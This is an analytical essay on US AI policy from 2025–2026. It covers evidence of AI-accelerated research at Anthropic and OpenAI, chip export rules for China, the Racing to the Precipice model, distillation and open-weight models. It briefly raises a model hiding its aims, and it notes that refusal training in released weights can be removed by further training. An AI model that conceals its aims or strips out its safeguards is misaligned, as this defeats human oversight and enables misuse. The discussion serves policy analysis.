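The dropped promise became relevant within nine months. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) adds that the company did not think its newest released model met the threshold on its own. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to stop, openly use its escape clause, or show that its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Under the July 2026 policy, it must pursue its research projects on security and monitoring, publish its findings, and submit any heavily redacted risk report to outside review. Meanwhile, it can keep developing more capable models, even if its security would not stop a foreign state from stealing them.

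## Whether policy sped up frontier development

Anthropic was improving its models faster in late 2026 than before. On the raised-risk reading, the shift to AI opportunity caused part of this acceleration and so made a catastrophe more likely. There is strong evidence that progress accelerated, but little that policy caused it. AI began to improve faster before Trump took office, and the later acceleration at Anthropic seems to come mostly from AI systems helping with the research. Whether faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely depends on whether safety work speeds up as well.

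### How fast frontier AI has improved

One basic measure is the compute used to train a single model. Outsiders estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran, or from the size of the model and its training data. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that training compute for frontier models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. It put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If compute had grown 4.5-fold a year from there, it would have reached about 7 × 10²⁶ by July 2025. xAI released Grok 4 that month, and Epoch put it at about 5 × 10²⁶. These rough estimates show no sign of a jump after the shift to AI opportunity.

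What models can do is harder to put on a single scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses four measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and a similar index for mathematics. In the mathematics index, the chance that model i answers question j correctly is

σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the question's difficulty, and aⱼ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns the result into a probability. Fitting this formula to real answers lets researchers compare models that took different tests.

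Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure and checked how well they predicted later results. Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as steeply. OpenAI had released the first widely known reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, four months before the 2023 order was revoked. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems with only five attempts at each, showed no acceleration. The other three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress in other fields may not have sped up as much.

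METR measures progress by a model's *time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. METR reported in March 2025 that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024. Later data gave a doubling time of about three and a half months for models released from 2024 on, or roughly tenfold growth a year instead of threefold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

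### The acceleration at Anthropic

The best evidence of a later acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

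The public estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because the data understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than others do.

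Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders largely have to trust METR's judgment. Anthropic's public account had been more modest. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two, while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report.

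Bloggers disagree about how to read METR's chart. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, finds that the data also fit a one-off jump with the Mythos models, followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could suggest only a jump, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

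| Measure | Change in pace | Date of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | None clearly visible | None |
| Epoch's index | Reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as others | Second half of 2024 |
| METR's time horizon | Doubling time falls from about 7 months to 3.5 | 2024 |
| Anthropic's internal index | About twice as fast | October 2025 |

None of these measures changed pace in January 2025. METR's baseline for Anthropic runs from roughly ten months before Trump took office to nine months after, and the acceleration began only at the end of that period. A policy can take nine months to have an effect, so the timing alone does not show whether policy caused the acceleration.

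### AI as a cause of faster AI research

METR's explanation suggests that policy had little effect. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, although other factors probably mattered in late 2025. It is also confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and most federal policies that could speed up development would do so by adding compute. However, AI assistants also run on chips, so a building boom could speed up research without making training runs larger.

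The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training a year later. METR disagrees, partly because of evidence it cannot publish. If nostalgebraist is right, the speedup came from a training method that appeared under Biden, so this explanation would also leave policy with only a small part.

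The companies report heavy use of AI in their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had been doing less work in total than the humans. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer was producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, though Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

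Doubling the overall pace of progress may require much larger gains for individual researchers, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In Cotra's calculation, progress comes from more compute and better methods. If each contributes one unit a year and compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total from two units to four. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, researchers' effective work must grow ninefold, the square of the threefold improvement.

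Cotra also allows for a smaller improvement in methods, which gives a range of four to nine. The easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra puts the current figure at perhaps ten, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report. In this simple model, a modest change in the supply of researchers has little effect on the pace.

The agents may also be less capable than benchmarks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on benchmarks with OpenAI's records of real work. Based on the benchmarks, the best models could handle 26.7-hour tasks with an 80% success rate at the start of September. Naam's estimate from OpenAI's records is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter.

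OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), covers this unevenness in detail. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents independently completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run models. These results make a quick leap to fully automated research less certain, but they do not refute METR's estimate, which concerns the rate of improvement on well-specified tasks.

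### What policy could have added

Private spending was already growing very fast before the 2025 shift. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together reported capital spending of about $150 billion in 2023, $250 billion in 2024 and $410 billion in 2025. In February 2026 they were planning about $650 billion for that year. Not all of this was for AI. Total spending rose by about two-thirds in both 2024, the last year under Biden, and 2025, the first under Trump.

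If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, 10% more compute brings a training run of a given size forward by about three weeks (log(1.1) ÷ log(4.5) of a year). Raising the four companies' 2025 spending by 10% would have cost $41 billion.

On 23 July 2025, Trump ordered agencies to speed up environmental reviews and permits for data centre projects that needed more than 100 megawatts of new power or cost at least $500 million. But most large data centres stand on private land and depend mainly on state and local permits. Federal reviews had not prevented fast construction before the order either. In 2024, xAI built a cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days, and work began in June on OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas.

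Electricity is a more serious limit. The Energy Department used emergency powers to keep old power plants open, beginning with a 1.4-gigawatt coal plant in Michigan in May 2025. But the administration halted construction of a 704-megawatt offshore wind farm for about a month, and the tax law of July 2025 cut short federal support for wind and solar power. It is unclear whether federal policy increased the overall power supply.

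In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Idaho National Laboratory. It aimed to have data centres running on its land by the end of 2027, so no model released by December 2026 could have been trained in them. Biden's order of January 2025 had set the same target date, so even after 2026 the sites may speed up development little more than Biden's policies would have.

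*Avoided compliance costs.* The unfinished federal reporting rule would hardly have slowed companies down. The Commerce Department expected compliance to take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies. At $200 an hour, that would have cost $1 million, or about 0.0002% of what the four technology companies spent in 2025. Staff could have done the paperwork while training continued. A very cautious company might have held a model back until it had answered the department's questions, but this would have delayed the model by at most 30 days, and the rule did not require it.

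*Government purchasing.* In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The combined maximum of $800 million is about 0.2% of the four technology companies' capital spending that year. Several AI companies also offered their products to federal agencies for a dollar or less, which may have won them users but brought in almost no money.

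The July 2025 tax law let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately. Under the old rules, they could have deducted 40% at once in 2025 and the rest over several years. At a 21% tax rate and a 7% discount rate, the change is worth about $1.40 for every $100 of servers. That adds up to billions of dollars when companies spend hundreds of billions. But the deduction applies to most business equipment, and Republicans would probably have passed it whatever they thought about AI safety.

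The policy shift's largest effect may have been on investor confidence, which is also the hardest effect to measure. Trump announced the Stargate project at the White House the day after revoking the 2023 order, and investors had good reason to think that Washington would not stand in the way. But they also had a commercial reason to invest. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds that the revenue of frontier companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

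The steady growth in capital spending is evidence against a large policy effect, but it doesn't rule one out. Increasing spending by two-thirds every year is hard, and growth might have slowed without a friendly government. If all these policies together gave developers a quarter more compute, which is a generous assumption, the same calculation implies that training runs came about eight weeks earlier. METR's estimate implies that Anthropic gained about a year, since in the year after October 2025 it made roughly two years of progress at the earlier pace.

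### Policies that slowed development

Some of the administration's other policies worked against faster development. It imposed 50% tariffs on steel and aluminium in June 2025, which made buildings and electrical equipment more expensive. But in April it had exempted computers and chips, by far the most expensive part of an AI data centre, from its broadest tariffs.

In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers use to work in the United States. The fee is small compared with what frontier companies pay leading researchers, but it may be too high for a start-up or a university. If the policy left a developer with 10% fewer researchers, methods would improve about 5% more slowly under Cotra's simple model (√0.9 ≈ 0.95). Overall progress would then be about 2.5% slower, a delay of roughly nine days a year.

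The administration also cancelled more than a thousand National Science Foundation grants and proposed cutting the agency's budget by more than half, though Congress largely rejected the budget cut. Cuts like these affect frontier companies slowly, mainly through the supply of new researchers. They could affect independent safety research sooner, because universities have no product revenue to replace a lost grant.

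The release controls of 2026 kept models from customers for less than three weeks and did not require companies to stop training new ones. OpenAI's experience suggests that even limits on training may not reduce total research. In August 2026, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted work on the model to more secure research environments. In the following week, the compute used for training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but about 85% of the lost compute went to other models. To slow development as a whole, a government would also have to limit what companies did with the freed chips.

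### Whether faster progress is more dangerous

Some safety work takes time that a company cannot easily speed up by spending more. Legislators need months to pass a law, and investigators can study an accident only after it has happened. Suppose that, at the old pace, models would become dangerous in 24 months and making them safe would also take 24 months. If capabilities then advance twice as fast and safety research one and a half times as fast, the dangerous models arrive after 12 months, when researchers have done only 18 of the 24 months' worth of work. But if safety research goes three times as fast, researchers finish after eight months, four months before the dangerous models arrive.

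Senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic were worried about the first possibility by September 2026. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. METR was studying Anthropic's acceleration at the time. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

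AI could also speed up safety research. OpenAI hopes that an automated AI researcher could work on *alignment*, the problem of making systems follow human intentions, and on defences against other AI systems. This is plausible for problems with a clear test of success, such as finding and fixing a software flaw, but less so for questions such as whether a model is hiding its aims. Epoch found its strongest evidence of acceleration in fields where computers can check the answers, so AI may help more with building capable models than with judging whether they are safe. OpenAI itself cautions against assuming that safety will keep pace.

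The outcome also depends on how much effort companies put into safety. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part of the assessment before METR reached a conclusion. Without figures on that split, outsiders cannot tell whether safety research is getting a fair share of the new AI labour.

Another reply is that a delay may help rivals. If one careful company slows down alone, a less careful one may take the lead. The same could happen between countries, though China's limited access to advanced chips restricts how fast its developers can catch up. Unused chips could also accumulate during a pause, causing progress to jump when the pause ends. These are good arguments for slowing down together, or for using a lead carefully, but they do not show that extra time is useless. After the Hugging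 Face attack, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and used the time to harden its research systems and extend its monitoring.

The policies that encouraged speed probably brought frontier models forward by weeks rather than years. If each model helps build the next, a head start of a few weeks would mainly make later models arrive a few weeks earlier. The shift's effect on speed looks larger when compared with a government that deliberately slowed the field, for instance by requiring companies to show that their safeguards were ready before each more capable model. But Biden's officials had drafted no such rule, and a binding one would probably have needed a law from Congress.

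## Chip exports and the race between the United States and China

The argument that the shift to AI opportunity lowered catastrophic risk depends on the American lead over China. The shift threatened that lead most directly in December 2025, when Trump decided to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to Chinese companies. Few of the chips arrived, mainly because the Chinese government kept them out, so the decision changed the balance of computing power much less than it could have under the American rules.

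### How export controls limit compute

AI companies need chips to run experiments and serve customers as well as to train models. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for research, not for training or running its public models. A country with few chips can still produce a good model, but it will struggle to run many experiments or serve many customers. The shortage becomes a greater disadvantage as AI agents take over more of the research.

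The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. The restrictions also cover chips made abroad with American technology, such as Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. Separate controls on chipmaking machines make it hard for China to produce substitutes. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that China's output of AI chips would be only 1–2% of American production in 2026. Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, did not plan to match Nvidia's H200 until the end of 2027.

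The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, the predecessor of the more powerful Blackwell. According to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Commerce Secretary Lutnick once defended selling China Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. But a buyer can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. The Institute for Progress calculated that Chinese companies could use H200s to build training clusters as powerful as American ones for about 50% more money. The number of chips China gets therefore matters at least as much as how powerful each chip is.

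### Racing to the precipice

A larger American lead might make people safer, but it does not do so automatically. The best-known argument that it might is in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, several teams compete to build a transformative AI system. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. More safety slows a team down, so its progress is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the most progress wins. The winner's system works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

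A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ, so its expected gain is less than that. If it stays behind, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is worthwhile if

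s − Δ > s(1 − e), or equivalently s > Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of no more than Δ/*e*, and the chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/*e*, or zero if the lead is at least as large as the enmity. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.4 gives a 20% chance of disaster. Halving the lead to 0.2 triples the chance to 60%.

This is the simplest case for chip controls, since they increase the lead, Δ. But they can also increase enmity, *e*. If controls widened the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance of disaster would rise from 60% to 67%. Nobody has measured how much hostility the controls create, so people who agree about the model can still disagree about the policy.

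The model's percentages are illustrations, not forecasts, and it also leaves out a lot. It has a single finish line, no treaties or inspections, and no chance of discovering a way to make AI safer without slowing down. Disaster comes only from an accident by the winner, so the model excludes terrorism, war between the competitors, and a winner that uses a fully controllable system to dominate everyone else. That last danger is one reason many Americans fear a Chinese victory.

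The model is also hard to apply to China because, if enmity is equal among all rivals, only the closest one limits the leader's safety. A leading American company's closest rival is usually another American company, and controls on exports to China do not change the distance between Anthropic and OpenAI. China could still matter more if hostility between the countries is much greater than hostility between American companies. For example, an American rival 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.2 would limit the leader's safety to 0.5, while a Chinese rival 0.3 behind with an enmity of 1 would limit it to 0.3. A wider lead over the Chinese rival would then raise the leader's safety, but only to 0.5, where the American rival becomes the limit.

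### Chip rules from 2025 to 2026

Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 tried to control where advanced chips went worldwide. It let 18 close allies buy freely and kept China largely shut out. Most other countries could each import the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027, with more available to approved data centre operators. The rule also required licences to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted open-weight models.

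The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally repeal it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) reports that companies then spent 18 months unsure which parts were still valid. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed most of the rule, including the control on model weights, in November 2026. By then the administration had used export law against Anthropic's models by private letter. Officials had promised a replacement in May 2025, but it was slow to appear, and the department withdrew a draft of new global rules in March 2026.

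Policy on sales to China changed more often. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with Biden's limits. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025, relented in July, and in August announced that Nvidia and its competitor AMD could sell certain chips there if they gave the government 15% of the proceeds. Fortune (2025) reports that Nvidia had no H20 revenue from China in the quarter to July, and that the government had not yet published a regulation putting the deal into effect. Chinese regulators later banned imports of the H20.

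The H200, almost six times as powerful as the H20, was a much bigger concession. Until January 2026, the government presumed it would refuse any application to sell the H200 to China. BIS then began to judge applications case by case, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) explains how Trump secured 25% of the revenue. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the chips, which come from Taiwan, had to enter the United States first, where the government charged an import tariff on them.

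The January rule limited sales of a given chip to China to half the volume of that chip sold to American customers. AI Frontiers argues that this cap did not protect the American advantage because it did not account for the two countries' total computing power, and proposes tying sales to what China can make for itself. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a policy memo from a security think tank, raises the more basic problem that the government had not settled what the controls were meant to achieve or how to measure their success.

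### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

For years, Chinese companies could legally rent American chips in other countries. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 opinion in which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided that providing computing power over a network was not an export. Until November 2026, BIS had no general licensing rule for data centres that rented out American chips.

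The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to a company that is headquartered in China or has a parent headquartered there. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a Chinese customer's work among them. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

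The threshold for significant compute is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, which gives 15,832 units. A Chinese company could therefore rent about 760 H200s before the rule applied. That is enough for useful research, but American developers use clusters of 100,000 chips or more.

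The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are mostly exempt. These provisions restore part of what the diffusion rule would have done in 2025. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

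### Forecasts for the H200

Before Trump's decision, the Institute for Progress estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would obtain 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026. Unrestricted sales of H200s would shrink that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The ranges are wide partly because Blackwell chips can calculate with four-bit numbers, which is faster but less precise. The United States gains more from its newer chips if companies learn to train models that way. The forecast with exports also depends on how much Chinese companies would spend.

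CNAS, a Washington security think tank, estimated that the January rule would permit about 900,000 H200s. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) estimated that the 25% fee would raise $6.5 billion, which implies sales of $26 billion, or roughly 960,000 chips at the price of about $27,000 each given by the financial site Fintool. The two estimates are close, and both are far below Chinese demand, since Fintool reports orders for more than two million chips.

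Actual sales were much lower than this. In July 2026, American officials still called the shipments trivial. The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) reports that the first deliveries made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in quarterly data centre revenue, which is fewer than 33,000 chips at $27,000 each. In the following quarter, which ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At the same price, that is about 89,000 chips, or fewer if the total includes other server equipment. In November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's acting chief executive, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped these shipments.

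A single company running all 89,000 chips for 90 days at 40% of their maximum eight-bit speed could perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly Epoch's estimate for training Grok 4. But several buyers shared the chips. A company with 10,000 could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in the same time, three times the estimate for GPT-4 but far below the American frontier of 2026.

The effect on the national totals was small. The table below adds these sales to the Institute for Progress forecast without exports. It counts an H200 as 0.44 of a Blackwell chip at eight-bit precision. It also assumes that the United States added compute equal to 3.1 million Blackwells in 2026, which is the number the institute expected to be installed worldwide by the end of 2025. The true American figure is probably higher, which would make the effect of the exports even smaller.

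| H200s reaching Chinese companies in 2026 | American advantage in compute made that year |
|---|---|
| None, and no smuggling | 21 to 49 times |
| About 120,000, the licensed sales up to October | About 15 to 38 times |
| Those plus 600,000 now stored in Hong Kong | About 7 to 18 times |
| Unrestricted sales | 1.2 to 6.7 times |

### Beijing's limits on imports

Chinese policy is keeping the chips in Hong Kong. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two people who said that about 600,000 H200s were waiting for permission to enter mainland China. Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese processors for running models and to import American ones only for training. It was reportedly willing to approve fewer than 200,000 in total. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

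American licences were more generous than this. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each was allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. But Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

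The reported stockpile of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $27,000 each, the chips would cost about $16 billion, several times the licensed sales that Nvidia disclosed. Either the anonymous sources overstated the number, or many of the chips arrived through sales that Nvidia recorded differently or that other sellers made. So the risk in the third row of the table may be smaller than it looks.

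Prices suggest that compute was scarce in China. By the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than six million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier and over $100,000 for each chip with its share of the server. Chinese companies also tried to buy much weaker chips in bulk. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) describes orders for more than three million RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules. According to Stan's *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (2026), Nvidia might fill only 5–10% of them.

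Both governments' policies caused this scarcity, and the prices can't show how much each contributed. But after January 2026, Beijing's limits on the H200 were plainly tighter than Washington's. If the aim was to keep China short of compute, a good part of the United States' success that year came from Chinese industrial policy, which Beijing can reverse at any time.

### Why the gap between models is so small

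Sacks estimated the American lead in 2026 at six to nine months. If only compute mattered, the lead should have been longer. When training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a 21-fold advantage in compute corresponds to about two years of progress, and a 49-fold advantage to more than two and a half. A lead of six to nine months corresponds to only a two- or threefold advantage.

The comparison is crude because American companies divide their chips among several rival developers and many customers, so no single training run gets the whole national advantage. The forecast also covers only chips made in 2026 and leaves out the older ones Chinese companies still had. But the difference is large enough to justify looking for other explanations.

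Licensed H200s cannot be the main reason Chinese developers have come so close to American ones. The Chinese model Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, before reports of the first H200 deliveries to the mainland, so the causes were mostly in place before Trump's concession on chip exports had any effect.

Smuggling is a better candidate. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as the middle estimate. If the middle estimate is right, the illegal trade in one year of Biden's presidency exceeded Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in the two quarters of 2026. The trade has clearly continued. AsiaOne reports that sellers in mainland China were offering servers with banned Blackwell chips for more than 20 million yuan,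 though nobody outside the trade knows how many they had.

Rented chips may have added as much or more, because companies could use them openly and did not have to move hardware. The shift to AI opportunity could have made a difference here, because the diffusion rule would have slowed the growth of data centres in countries such as Malaysia from May 2025. The administration did not enforce it, which left Chinese companies with more places to rent chips for a year and a half. But the rule would not have ended renting, and no public figures show how much of the rented compute went into Chinese frontier models.

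Chip controls do even less to prevent *distillation*, in which a developer sends a stronger model many prompts, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer can copy some of the stronger model's skills this way without paying for all the experiments that produced them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

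Distillation helps explain how a follower can stay close with less compute. It is much less useful for overtaking, because the answers must come from an existing model. The follower also still needs chips to train its models and serve customers. The figure of sixteen million exchanges does not measure how much the resulting models improved. Chinese researchers have also published important methods of their own, and a country short of chips has a strong reason to use them efficiently.

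If distillation is a large part of the explanation, a government that wants to preserve the lead should care about who can use American models as well as who can buy American chips. Selling access as widely as possible, a central aim of the 2025 shift, gives rivals more opportunities to copy the models. But American companies also sold access worldwide under Biden, so only restricting customers would have made much difference.

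### Nvidia's case for selling

Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in selling to China, which its chief executive, Jensen Huang, described as a $50 billion opportunity (Fortune, 2025). Huang also says that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). The argument is that the United States keeps customers, revenue for research and some influence over how AI develops if Chinese developers build their software for Nvidia's chips, whereas developers who cannot buy those chips will help Huawei improve its own.

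Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues, as Huang does, that cutting China off from American chips will push it to develop better ones and ultimately weaken American leadership. On this view, export controls give the United States a lead now but leave it with a smaller one later, and without whatever leverage it has as China's supplier.

The Institute for Progress replies that China was already building its own chip industry as fast as it could. Its factories could not meet domestic demand, so imported chips would add to its computing power instead of replacing Huawei's. Just Security doubts that sales would keep China dependent for long, because Chinese companies are developing software that runs on both countries' chips.

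Beijing's conduct in 2026 supports part of each argument. Chinese officials kept Nvidia chips out while Chinese companies were paying triple for servers, so they evidently thought, as Huang's argument implies, that cheap access to the chips would hurt domestic producers. But their refusal also suggests that the United States could not have made China dependent simply by offering to sell, because Beijing could see the danger and decline.

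How long the lead has to last also matters. A second Brookings commentary discusses an argument by Sullivan and Tal Feldman that much depends on whether AI is heading quickly towards superintelligence or will level off for a long time. A temporary advantage in compute could be decisive if superintelligence is close, but a long plateau would give China time to build its own industry, and market share might then count for more. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic in 2026 makes a fast path to superintelligence harder to dismiss and weakens the argument for selling chips now in return for influence in the 2030s.

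### Chips, safety rules and the American lead

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would reduce the American lead by perhaps 1–2%. This is a rough calculation by a blogger sympathetic to those demands, and a strict approval system could reduce the lead considerably more. But the loss would have to be many times larger to be comparable to the effect of unrestricted H200 sales, which would have cut the American advantage at least threefold, based on Institute for Progress figures.

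Biden's policy combined light duties on American developers with tight limits on chips for China. The 2025 shift removed the 2023 order's reporting duty, which had hardly slowed American companies, and then loosened the chip limits, which had slowed Chinese ones. Anyone who thinks the American lead protects the world should therefore have worried more about the H200 decision than about the reporting duty. The view that the shift lowered risk is mistaken about the direction of chip policy.

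Those who say the shift raised the risk are right about the direction, but they can identify little actual harm so far. Chinese companies received perhaps 120,000 licensed chips, but they had come close to the American frontier months earlier. The gap in the rules for third countries may have helped them more, though its size is unknown. Neither Biden's chip rules nor Trump's required American companies to use a longer lead to work on safety.

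## Government support for open-weight models

Export controls on chips limit how many copies of its own model a Chinese company can run. They lose much of that effect once the company publishes the weights, because anyone with enough hardware can then run the model, including people in the United States. As part of the shift to AI opportunity, the July 2025 Action Plan encouraged American companies to publish weights too. By the end of 2026, this had probably done little to give more people access to dangerous capabilities, because the Biden administration had also declined to restrict open-weight models and the most capable ones now come from China.

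### What a developer gives up

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer ban abusive users or fix weaknesses found later. The only safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which users can undo with further training. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, concludes that releasing a dangerous model's weights creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

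In September 2025, Anthropic noticed that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. It banned their accounts and alerted the victims. If the hackers had run a downloaded model on their own computers, no developer could have noticed.

Open weights also help people who work on safety. Researchers can study a model's internal workings as well as its answers, which some of the British institute's research requires. Network defenders get a tool that no supplier can withdraw and whose refusals they can remove. The victim of the Hugging Face attack turned to a Chinese model after American ones refused to help.

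The danger a release adds therefore depends on what people can already get elsewhere. If a better model is free to download, releasing a weaker one helps an attacker very little.

### The 2024 report and the 2025 plan

The 2023 order had asked the Commerce Department for advice on open-weight models, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its response on 30 July 2024. *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* considers three options: restricting the release of weights, monitoring the most capable models while keeping the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA chose the second, recommending that the government not restrict weights "at this time" but stay ready to act quickly on specific risks. NTIA's press release (2024) had a more positive tone and used the phrase "embracing openness".

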